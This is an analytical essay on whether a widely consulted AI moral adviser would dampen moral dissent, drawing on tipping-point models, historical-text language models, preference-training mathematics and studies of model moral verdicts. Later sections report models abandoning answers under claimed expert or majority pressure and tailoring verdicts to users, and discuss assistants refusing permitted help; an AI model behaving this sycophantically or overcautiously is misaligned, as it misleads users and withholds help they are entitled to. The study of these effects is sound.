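The critical mass depended on which language model the agents ran on, the size of the group, and which word was already established, although it settled at a stable value once the group was large enough. In large groups of agents running on a DeepSeek model, a minority of 3% could replace one emotion word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. For another pair of words, the thresholds were closer, at 21% and 29%. In the most extreme case, one word replaced another without any committed agents, and no number of committed agents could restore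 the original word.

Centola's model can produce a milder version of the same asymmetry. If people like the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% is enough to overturn the convention. If they prefer the old name, the minority must be larger. The people in Centola's experiment had no reason to prefer either name, whereas language models seem to favour some words over others before the game begins.

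If the same were true of moral verdicts, a group of AI agents could easily adopt a view their training favoured and be very hard to move from it. Flint and colleagues did not test this, and a preference between two words for an emotion may have little in common with a moral view. Shymanski and colleagues also warn that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations, so these thresholds are poor evidence about human groups. They are better evidence about AI agents, which increasingly work in teams and have to agree among themselves.

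### An adviser that repeats the established view

None of these studies includes an adviser that everyone consults, so we can only infer how one would affect the tipping point. The closest case is a population in which some people are committed to the established view. *Evolution of opinions on social networks in the presence of competing committed groups* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2011) added such people to the earlier simulation. A committed minority needed about 10% of the population to overturn the old opinion when nobody was committed to it, and more when some people were. When the two committed groups were equal in size, the old opinion stayed dominant until each group reached about 16% of the population, after which neither opinion dominated.

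Those defenders spoke no more often than anyone else, whereas a popular adviser would speak to everybody. *The Naming Game in Social Networks* (2010) studied a signal that reaches the whole population, as mass media do. Where several opinions had coexisted, even a very weak signal favouring one eventually led everyone to adopt it. No committed minority opposed the signal, so this does not show that the signal would have overcome such a minority.

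Centola's model allows a more direct estimate. Suppose each person still goes by the last 12 names they heard, but some of those names come from an adviser that always repeats the same name. The table gives approximate tipping points for a large group if people weigh the adviser's answer the same as anyone else's.

| Share of what people hear that comes from the adviser | Minority needed if the adviser repeats the old name | Minority needed if the adviser repeats the new name |
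|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 24% |
| 10% | 28% | 16% |
| 25% | 38% | No minority needed |
| 50% | No minority is large enough | No minority needed |

An adviser that people rarely consult makes change only slightly harder, but one that supplies half of what they hear makes it impossible, because the new name can never be more common than the old one in their memories. This would be a form of lock-in, in which alternatives can no longer displace the dominant view. The last column shows that the same adviser could also bring about a change that hardly anyone had asked for. The result doesn't depend on whether the new view is right, so an adviser that held back the abolitionists would have held back the eugenicists too.

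The table probably understates the effect, because people may trust an adviser more than a stranger. In one of Granovetter's examples, friends count twice as much as strangers, which is enough to make someone join who would otherwise have stayed out. The table also assumes that the minority stays the same size. Centola's confederates worked for the researchers and never wavered, but real dissenters can consult the adviser too. A movement with 30% of the population would succeed in Centola's model. If the adviser talked a third of its members out of the cause, it would have 20% and fail, even if nobody else consulted the adviser.

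*Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) found that a committed minority can overturn a convention with fewer members when the rest of the population holds a wider variety of opinions. An AI judge that gave everyone the same answer might also reduce that variety and so raise the tipping point, even for questions on which it had no strong view.

All this assumes that most people really hold the established view, which is not always true. *Modelling social norms* lists several reasons why a norm can survive after people have privately turned against it. They may hide their opinions, wrongly believe that they are in the minority, or even punish others for breaking a rule that they dislike themselves. In such a case, an adviser that accurately reported majority opinion would help to end the norm, like the poll in Andreoni's experiment. A reader's comment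 under Özden's essay cites a real example from a study by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn. When Saudi men learned what other men actually thought about women working outside the home, the share who accepted help finding their wives a job rose by nine percentage points.

To have this effect, the adviser would need accurate information about what people think in private. A language model is trained mostly on what people have been willing to write down. When a norm survives because people keep quiet, those writings make the norm look more popular than it is.

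## Language models trained only on old texts

A historical-text model is a language model trained only on text published before a chosen date. Researchers can now build one that approximates a language model people might have consulted on moral questions in 1930, which would have learned its morals from the books and newspapers of the time. This allows a partial test of premise 4 of the dampening argument, that an AI judge's verdict leans towards majority opinion, because a judge that follows the prevailing opinion of its age should also share that age's moral errors.

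Asking a current assistant to answer like a Victorian is a poor substitute for using a model trained only on old texts. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions drawn from English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. The best current models closely imitated the style of a given year but exaggerated whatever differs most from modern norms, for instance by making female characters too pious. A test of premise 4 needs the errors people actually made, which may not be the ones modern readers expect.

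### How developers keep later text out

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie-1930, one of the largest language models trained only on historical text. It has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Nearly all of this text was originally on paper, and the developers used older software to convert the scanned pages into text because newer AI tools sometimes insert modern facts.

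Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens. Almost 98% of its training text comes from Harvard Library's digitised books, from which the team removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes. To teach the model to answer questions without copying a modern AI's habits, they built example answers from passages written before 1913. Each answer could contain only words from its passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

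Talkie's developers took a bigger risk at this stage by using a language model to judge its answers. According to its model card, the conversational version, *talkie-1930-13b-it*, first learned from old etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides, and the judging came in a further round of training. Luo and colleagues think that training of this kind inevitably brings in modern habits. They also report that Talkie correctly names the American president of 1936, so some text from after its cutoff must have reached it.

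Filtering by date can fail badly. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to build a model of classical Chinese using only texts from 1840 or earlier, and dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names up to 1840, it added the next reign name, which began in 1851. Liu redated the books and trained a new model, but a further search still found at least four whole books that seemed to be later than 1840.

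If a modern editor's introduction brought a modern attitude to slavery into the training text, that attitude would be harder to recognise than an emperor's name, because nothing in the model's answers would show where it came from.

### Twelve moral questions for a 1930 model

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared the moral verdicts of Talkie-1930 with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It used twelve old survey questions, chosen from two large collections, that asked for a moral evaluation and made sense in both periods. The questions covered married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, hitting children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high office, police permits for guns, and openly homosexual teachers.

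The researchers rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence with no moral words in it. They then obtained a verdict as follows:

1. They asked the model to complete the sentence with a one-word judgment.
2. They put that word into the sentence, added "The reason is that", and asked the model to continue in at most twelve words.
3. They did this 25 times for each question and chose one answer to represent the model, giving priority to the side it took most often.

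They used two steps because the 1930 model tended to repeat its verdict as its reason when the sentence simply continued with "because".

On interracial marriage, the answer the researchers chose from the 1930 model was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". On the death penalty for murder, the model's one-word verdict was "justifiable", and its reason was that no punishment could be too harsh for such a terrible crime. GPT-5.5 took the opposite side from the 1930 model on ten of the twelve questions.

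Only some of these ten disagreements are clearly errors by the 1930 model, since many people still support the death penalty, and abortion and euthanasia remain in dispute. The answer about interracial marriage is the clearest error. It is also a prediction about how such marriages turn out, so people could have tested it by looking at the couples who had married anyway.

The figure of ten also overstates how far the two models differ on morals in general, because Yakura and colleagues sought contested questions. From one of their two collections, they put forward those on which public opinion had moved furthest. They also made GPT-5.5 choose one of two sides, because in 94 of its first 300 attempts it had commented on the question instead of taking a side.

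There is also some doubt about the 1930 model, because the study's main text describes a model tuned for conversation but its appendix says the model had no instruction tuning. If the researchers used the conversational version, another language model's judgments had already shaped its answers.

Yakura and colleagues compared the 1930 model's answers to eight of the questions with the oldest available Gallup poll on each. The model agreed with the majority on five. Random guessing would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time, so this is hardly evidence that Talkie followed majority opinion.

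It is not good evidence against premise 4 either, because the polls were taken after the model's training texts were written. Gallup began polling in 1935, and the poll on sex before marriage dates from 1969. The abortion poll, from 1962, asked about a specific case, whereas the model's sentence was general. Without that poll, the model matched five of seven.

GPT-5.5 learned from the writing of people who had spent much of a century arguing against the views of 1930, mostly without any AI to advise them. If nearly everyone had consulted a 1930 model from the start, its successors might have had much less of that writing to learn from. GPT-5.5's different verdicts therefore don't show that a widely consulted AI judge would correct itself as developers retrain it on newer writing.

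In the study's main experiment, 240 people each predicted and discussed the verdicts of one of the two models. Those given the 1930 model stopped rating people of a century ago as more moral than people today. Participants often told the 1930 model that it endorsed equality in general but abandoned it when judging particular groups. Bentham had noticed the same kind of inconsistency in the law of his time. The old texts evidently contained a principle that counted against some of the model's verdicts, but the model applied it unevenly.

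### Moral views in other historical-text models

Ranke-4B is a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. *History LLMs*, by its developers Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, reports that such models reproduce the beliefs and "normative judgments" of their period more reliably than a modern model instructed to answer as if it were in the past. The article gives no examples of the models' moral answers, so it adds little to the evidence on premise 4. The range of cutoff dates could still be useful, because if the 1913 and 1946 models disagreed about whether married women should work, researchers could look for the cause in the text published between those years.

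*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives examples from models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Prompted with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for local office. The larger model wrote in the style of a demographer and invented statistics that contradicted each other within three lines. A reader who distrusted the stereotype might still have believed the statistics, much as many educated people believed the eugenicists.

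The phrase itself made a hostile answer more likely. Given a neutral opening for a news report, the larger model wrote a birth notice. So the samples show that the models had learned the prejudice, but not how often it would appear in ordinary advice.

An older and cruder method does cover a time when slavery was legal in Britain's colonies and much of the United States. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) measured how closely "slavery" was associated with words for virtue and vice in English books from 1800 to 1999. The word started on the border between the two and moved towards vice over the period, with a drop around the American Civil War.

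The average position could have been on the border because half the writers condemned slavery and half defended it, even if few were neutral. A judge that learned only the average would have missed the abolitionists' arguments.

### Whose views the old texts contain

The people who wrote for print were richer and better educated than most of the population, so these models overrepresent people like them. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen found that Talkie's characters were often Londoners, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. He notes that the printed record left out many women and others. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that their own test has the same limit, because published writing mostly records "elite experience".

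This makes a historical-text model a better guide to the consensus among people with power than to majority opinion. That consensus may matter more for the dampening argument, because it is the one moral dissenters depart from. Talkie's failure to match a poll could therefore mean either that the model departed from its sources or that it accurately reflected sources that disagreed with the public.

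Later generations also decided which texts to keep. The AI researcher Owain Evans, who proposed such models in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, describes a "shadow of the future on past data" that arises because people store what they care about. Libraries have good reason to preserve and digitise Benjamin Lay's book now that his side has won. The writings of equally angry dissenters whose causes failed are probably harder to find, so these models may have the same survivorship bias as lists of famous dissenters.

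Finally, these models reason poorly. Luo and colleagues gave them easy multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. TypewriterLM scored 43% and Talkie 56%, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 77%. Bentham reached his verdict on same-sex relations by working through one alleged harm after another, which models this weak probably can't do. A more capable model trained on the same old texts might disagree with the consensus in those texts more often.

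### Asking a model from before 1750 about slavery

A better test would use a model whose training text ended before 1750 and ask it whether slavery is wrong. Nearly everyone now agrees on the answer, whereas several of Yakura's questions are still in dispute. There was also only a little antislavery writing in English by 1750. Sandiford and Lay had published their books, but Woolman had not yet published his.

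The model's most common answer would show whether it repeated the moral error of the period its training texts came from, and its rare answers would show whether it could also produce the correction. Yakura and colleagues took 25 samples for each question, which is enough to find the most common answer but not a rare one.

| How often the model condemns slavery | Chance of seeing this at least once in 25 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
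|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 100 | 22% | about 300 |
| 1 answer in 1,000 | 2.5% | about 3,000 |
| 1 answer in 10,000 | 0.25% | about 30,000 |

A rare answer could also be an accident, since a model that picks words partly at random will sometimes write "wrong" for no reason. Researchers would therefore need to ask the question in many wordings and read the reasons the model gives. They could also ask about harmless practices, such as beekeeping, to find out how often the model condemns things by chance.

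Researchers should train two versions of the model, one with the known antislavery tracts and one without. If only the first condemned slavery for good reasons, it would probably be repeating what Sandiford and Lay had written, and a judge of that kind would need dissenters to speak first. If the second also condemned it for good reasons, for instance by applying the Golden Rule as the Germantown protesters did, then anyone who took the age's own principles seriously could have reached the correct verdict. If neither did, that would support premise 4, although the cause might equally be poor reasoning rather than the old texts.

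The rule for choosing texts would also matter. Liu includes anything written before the end date, even if it was published much later. This would allow the Germantown protest of 1688, which a judge of 1750 could not have learned from because it was still unpublished. Choosing texts by publication date is therefore better for this purpose.

Nobody seems to have published such a test. Liu knows of several English models trained on historical text and documented in detail, all with end dates between 1875 and 1946. Those dates all fall after Britain and the United States had abolished slavery, so the models' answers would reflect the abolitionists' victory. The main obstacle to an earlier model is probably the shortage of text. TypewriterLM's collection begins in 1700, but most of it dates from the nineteenth century. Evans suggests that a weak model trained on genuine old text could write additional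 training text for a stronger one. This would be risky here, because the weak model might leave out the rare views that the test is meant to find.

Researchers could also measure rare views without drawing thousands of samples. They could give the model a sentence condemning slavery, say that it comes from a Quaker tract or a planter's letter, and read off the probability the model assigns to it. Underwood and colleagues propose a similar experiment on the history of manners. Talkie did best of the models they tested this way, but they think no model is yet accurate enough for such an experiment.

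If one in 10,000 of the judge's answers condemned slavery and 100,000 people each asked once, about ten would receive the dissenting verdict. The earlier calculation gave the same number of dissenters for 100,000 people who each thought independently and had the same chance of reaching that verdict. If the developers made the judge always give its most probable answer, nobody would receive the dissenting verdict. Preference training, which narrows the range of a model's answers, could have nearly the same effect.

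## Present language models and majority moral opinion

The usual method of preference training makes a language model side with a majority of its raters far more often than the size of the majority justifies, and a short calculation shows by how much. This supports premise 4 of the dampening argument, that an AI judge's verdict leans towards majority opinion. Measurements of real models support the premise less clearly.

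A model's answers may be less varied than people's, side with the majority, or be wrong, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A model that told everyone that eating meat is wrong would give less varied answers than people do, but it would side with a minority in nearly every country. A model that condemns slavery sides with the majority and is right.

### How preference training enlarges a majority

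Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer. The score is called a reward. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of such methods, explain the usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model. It holds that the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

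odds of preferring A to B = exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B)).

If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the odds are 1.5, so the rewards differ by the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.405.

Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. They also penalise it for moving away from the reference model, which is the same model before this stage, because otherwise it might drift into odd text that happens to score well. The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability *q* and the adjusted model gives it with probability *p*. Training looks for the *p* that maximises

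*p* *r*(A) + (1 − *p*) *r*(B) − β[*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))].

The first two terms are the average reward. The expression in square brackets, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the adjusted model has moved from the reference model. At the maximum, a tiny change in *p* makes no difference to the total, which gives

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = β[ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))],

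and therefore

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β).

The adjusted model's odds equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power of 1/β. If the reference model is neutral between A and B, and β is 0.1, a 60 to 40 preference for A (odds of 1.5) becomes odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The adjusted model then gives answer A about 98% of the time.

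*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proved this result for the two most common training methods and reported that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often a model would give answer A if the reference model were neutral.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
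| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

When β is 0.1, a view that 10% of raters prefer would appear in about one answer in 3.5 billion, so dissenters would get almost no help from such a judge while they were few. If their share of the raters rose from 49% to 51%, the proportion of answers supporting their view would rise from 2% to 98% in a judge newly trained with a β of 0.01.

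The favoured view need not have majority support. If 40% of raters prefer one answer and 30% prefer each of two others, then under the same formula with a β of 0.1, the model gives the first answer about 90% of the time.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) studies a different distortion, caused by the reference model. The paper sets β to 1, so that the raters' odds pass through unchanged. If 60% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives B nine times out of ten, the adjusted model's odds for A are 1.5 × 1/9, or one to six, and it gives A only 14% of the time. In the extreme case, which the paper calls "preference collapse", the reference model never gives A, so the adjusted model never does either, however many raters prefer it.

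Xiao and colleagues looked for this in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating pairs of answers to the same request. The reference models usually gave one answer in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward models divided it more evenly. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a model multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so a long answer ends up with a tiny probability. Two answers of different lengths can express the same moral verdict, so this experiment shows little about verdicts.

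The majority differs between the two analyses. The raters' preferences dominate when β is small, while a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model and so to the people who wrote its training text. In the example where the reference model favours B nine times out of ten, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the model's share of A answers from 14% to 87%.

All of these figures assume that training runs to completion. Xiao and colleagues note that developers can stop early, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. When the researchers changed the penalty to reward variety as well, the mismatch between the reward model's preferences and the trained model's fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The form of the penalty therefore seems to cause a good part of the mismatch, but not all of it.

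The Bradley-Terry model is also too simple. Raheja and Pochhi point out that people's preferences are sometimes circular, and that comparing two answers at a time cannot show whether raters belong to groups with different preferences. A 60 to 40 result might come from two groups with firm and opposite convictions, or from people who are all slightly unsure. Slocum and colleagues observe that enlarging a majority can be useful in the second case. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one dataset they used, and researchers attribute much of that to random error, which a majority vote would remove. But the training method does not distinguish such errors from moral convictions, such as those about slavery.

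The most important difference between the formula and a real AI judge is that raters usually compare whole answers rather than bare verdicts, and may choose one because it is clearer or more tactful. If their instructions favour balance, training may produce a judge that avoids taking sides instead of one that sides with the majority. This seems to be why GPT-5.5 tended not to choose a side in the comparison with the 1930 model.

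### Dilemmas from an advice forum

The most direct measurement of premise 4 comes from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Giuseppe Russo and three colleagues. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel or a decision and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer asks whether it is acceptable to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. Other users reply with a verdict and usually a reason.

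Language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text and might have memorised the replies. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each post in neutral language, asked it three times whether the rewrite still looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7% that it never identified as one. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. They tested ten models from six families (GPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen), asking each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments on it. They then compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of the model's answers that called it acceptable.

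Among single models, the GPT models, which included o1 and o3-mini, came closest to people, with an average difference of 25 percentage points. The Claude models differed by 28 points. Pooling all the models' answers reduced the difference to 22 points. The models did well on dilemmas where at least 90% of people agreed, but the GPT models' difference rose to about 34 points where people were almost evenly split. On these dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

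This is good evidence that the models' verdicts varied less than people's, but weaker evidence that they followed the majority. If a model always gives the same verdict on a dilemma that divides people 55 to 45, it differs from people by 45 points when its verdict matches the majority's and by 55 when it matches the minority's. Both differences are large, so a large average difference on divided cases does not show which side the models took. An earlier version of the study reported that the repeated verdict was usually "Acceptable". A model that usually gives this verdict would agree with the majority on some divided questions and the minority on others, depending on which side approved of the behaviour.

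The researchers also compared the reasons that the models and people gave. They used a language model to extract the values each reason appealed to, and grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for the models and for people, but the models relied on their top ten much more heavily. Those ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, whereas people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

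Comparing the crowd with any one person would also show part of this difference, since most people have favourite arguments. Comparing one adviser with a crowd is still appropriate here, because a single widely consulted judge would replace the crowd. Someone who posts a dilemma on the forum may read thirty opinions, including an argument that nobody in the family would have made, whereas someone who asks a model will most likely read about autonomy and care.

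The people in this study were users of one English-language forum who enjoy judging strangers, and their majority opinion may not match that of any other group. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Supplying a model with values that people commonly mention narrowed the gap considerably, so instructions can at least partly correct the models' narrowness.

### What newer models know but leave out

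Results on newer models suggest that they can produce many more moral considerations than they usually mention. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. Models missed many of these points when they answered the dilemmas in the ordinary way. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write their own checklists, and used another language model to assess how much of the philosophers' content these contained.

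| Model | Philosophers' points covered in an ordinary answer | Covered in a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 81% |

The models' checklists also contained points that the philosophers had missed. In a comparison of eleven models on 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's checklist and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. They chose dilemmas on which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, so the selection favoured the philosophers.

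The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because Llama 3.2 3B is a tiny model. If it can cover 81% of the philosophers' points, the test may be rather easy to pass with a long list of general concerns. Listing a consideration is also easier than giving it the right weight. Still, the gap between the two columns is large for every model. A model may give an unusual argument when asked for a full list but leave it out when asked only what to do, which is probably what most people seeking advice ask.

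### Whether rival assistants answer alike

Premise 3 is that everyone receives the same verdict on the same case. Several AI companies share the market, so this premise is more plausible if their models tend to agree. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that models from different companies give strikingly similar answers even to questions with no correct answer. They tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model.

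To compare the answers, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means the lists match, and unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

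Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) and concluded that the published evidence does not establish the claim. They mainly object to the comparison with unrelated texts, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which makes them similar even if they express different ideas. They found that such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that unrelated answers are only a reference for the scale.

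Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the rest were spread across many less common images, such as a sculptor or a pickpocket, rather than forming a second cluster. In the original researchers' data, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

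This correction does little to rule out rival assistants acting as a single judge. Models from three competing companies chose the same metaphor for time, a river, four times out of five. If they agreed as often on a contested moral question, most people would hear the same verdict whichever assistant they used. But the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and neither study measured how often people choose it. If 80% of people would choose it too, the models have only learned what people say.

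The less common metaphors also add less variety than they seem to, because many came from five models that tended to list several metaphors in an answer. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85%. Asking for something original changed the wording of the answers and made the most common idea less dominant, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

The similarity of models' metaphors is only a rough guide to the similarity of their moral answers. It doesn't matter whether a model compares time to a glacier, but its developers may have deliberately trained it on how to discuss abortion. Moral answers could be more uniform than metaphors if the three companies have similar rules, or less uniform if their rules differ.

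### A majority in one country and a minority in another

Most Swedes accept same-sex relationships and most Nigerians do not. A model that gives both the same approving answer matches the majority view in Sweden and contradicts the one in Nigeria. Premise 4 therefore needs to specify which majority it refers to, and there may be no good way to choose one for a judge used worldwide.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared models with two international surveys. In one survey, people in 55 countries judged 19 kinds of conduct, including divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes. On a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), the average human score was −0.58. The five models compared with this survey averaged between 0.10 and 0.47, which suggests that they were far more permissive than world opinion.

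This is poor evidence about present assistants. The models were GPT-2 and other very small ones. The researchers measured whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" or to the same sentence with "never"; they did not ask the models for advice. A model could give the first sentence a higher probability for reasons unrelated to morals, for instance because its training text contained more approving phrases than disapproving ones. The survey also asked about bribery and political violence, and liberal values are unlikely to explain the models' permissive results on bribery.

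The models' scores also varied much less between countries than people's did. If large models share this weakness, they will tend to miss when a view is ordinary in one country and scandalous in another.

A judge that sided with a minority could still reduce dissent. In Nigeria, a widely trusted and permissive AI judge might first strengthen the people who disagree with the local majority. If it persuaded most of the population, it would then discourage anyone who disagreed with the new majority. Whether the first effect counts as moral progress depends on whether the judge is right, but the second would occur either way. Premise 4 is therefore stronger than the dampening argument requires. The judge only has to lean consistently towards one view, and that view has to prevail, whether or not the majority held it at first.

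### Pressure, order and framing

A judge that changes its verdict when users object would be less uniform than premise 3 assumes. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested how easily models change their answers. They gave nine models 2,000 moral questions with two possible answers each, then repeated the questions and claimed, without argument, that experts or most people favoured one of the answers.

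On moral questions, the models gave up 37.1% of the answers that the test counted as right when the strongest version of this pressure pointed away from them. They corrected 36.8% of their wrong answers when it pointed towards the right ones. On factual questions, they gave up 31.8% of their right answers and corrected 40.2% of their wrong ones. The models thus had some ability to tell good pressure from bad on factual questions, but apparently none on moral ones.

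The moral result has a less interesting explanation, however. Before any pressure, the models chose the "right" moral answer only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. GPT-4o scored 48.6%. If a model's first answers are no better than guesses, there is no reason to expect it to keep its right answers under pressure more often than its wrong ones. Such a low score from a capable model may also mean that the two-answer format did not suit the questions.

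The models differed widely. GPT-4o changed its moral answers about 14% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about 65%. The other seven models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and all nine are well behind current models. In both directions, the models yielded more when asked to reason before answering and less when told to judge independently of other people's opinions. A dissenter could therefore use the same pressure as a conformist, but a conformist can truthfully say that most people agree.

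*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.4-pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, each with one consideration in favour of an action and one against. A program playing the user presented every dilemma in many versions, which produced 48,000 conversations. In some versions the user first said what they thought they should do, which moved the models' judgments towards the user's view by at most 6.5% on average.

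That figure isn't directly comparable with the much worse 37%, because Kim and Flanigan's users invoked experts and majorities, whereas Tennant and colleagues' users only stated an opinion. The newer models were also unstable in other ways. Reversing the order of the two considerations changed the verdict in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and spreading them over two messages instead of one changed it in 10% to 24%. Remarks about the weather made no difference, but Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, so some distractions may affect models much more than others.

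Two neighbours with the same dilemma could therefore receive opposite verdicts because one of them mentioned the objection first. This counts against premise 3, and it might do some accidental good. In Zollman's models, a group benefits when a few members continue with an unpopular option, for whatever reason. A neighbour who received the less common verdict would also receive arguments for it. Tennant and colleagues found that language models adapt both their verdicts and their reasons to what the user believes, so a lone dissenter could use one to work out the best case for an unpopular view, just as a slaveholder could have used one to work out the best case for slavery.

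This variety may not last. Tennant and colleagues reasonably treat it as a defect, since the order in which two facts are presented doesn't affect what a person ought to do. Removing it would bring models closer to the judge that premise 3 describes, as would Anthropic's training against sycophancy.

Kim and Flanigan cite work by Cheung and colleagues which found that models show an exaggerated omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by action more severely than harm caused by inaction. This bias could directly favour existing practices. An adviser with it could condemn a practice, as many people in eighteenth-century Britain condemned slavery, and still discourage each person from acting against it.

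### Refusing to help break an unjust rule

An assistant can also affect dissent by refusing requests, as developers train it to do in some cases. An assistant that was generally reluctant to help people break rules would hinder dissenters whose cause requires breaking them. Ralph Sandiford needed a printer willing to ignore the Quaker overseers of the press. Enslaved people who escaped broke the law, and in the United States the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 punished anyone who helped them. An assistant with this reluctance might have told a user at that time that slavery was unjust but refused to suggest a safe route north.

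Such a refusal would not show up in a test that records only verdicts. People could still reach a deviant verdict, but they would find it harder to act on. In her account of abolition, Elizabeth Anderson gives much of the credit to acts such as running away and breaking tools. On her view, an assistant that discussed injustice frankly but helped only with lawful protest could remove much of what makes protest effective.

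Developers have a serious reason for caution, because people who want to break a good rule will also describe it as unjust. An assistant usually hears one side and cannot check it. But the harm a mistake could do varies a great deal between requests. Helping someone write an anonymous pamphlet against a company's policy is much less dangerous than helping someone get past a bank's security checks, even if both break a rule. An assistant that considered only whether a rule existed would side with whoever had made it. If it also considered the likely harm, the fairness of the rule and the authority behind it, it could help with the pamphlet and refuse to help with the security checks.

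### Whether the majority's answers are wrong

None of these measurements can show that a model shares a moral error of its own time. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* rates a model higher the closer its verdicts are to those of the forum's users. Kim and Flanigan compare answers with the labels in a standard test, and say they do not regard these labels as moral truth. By the first standard, a perfect model in Pennsylvania in 1688 would have approved of slaveholding about as often as the colonists did.

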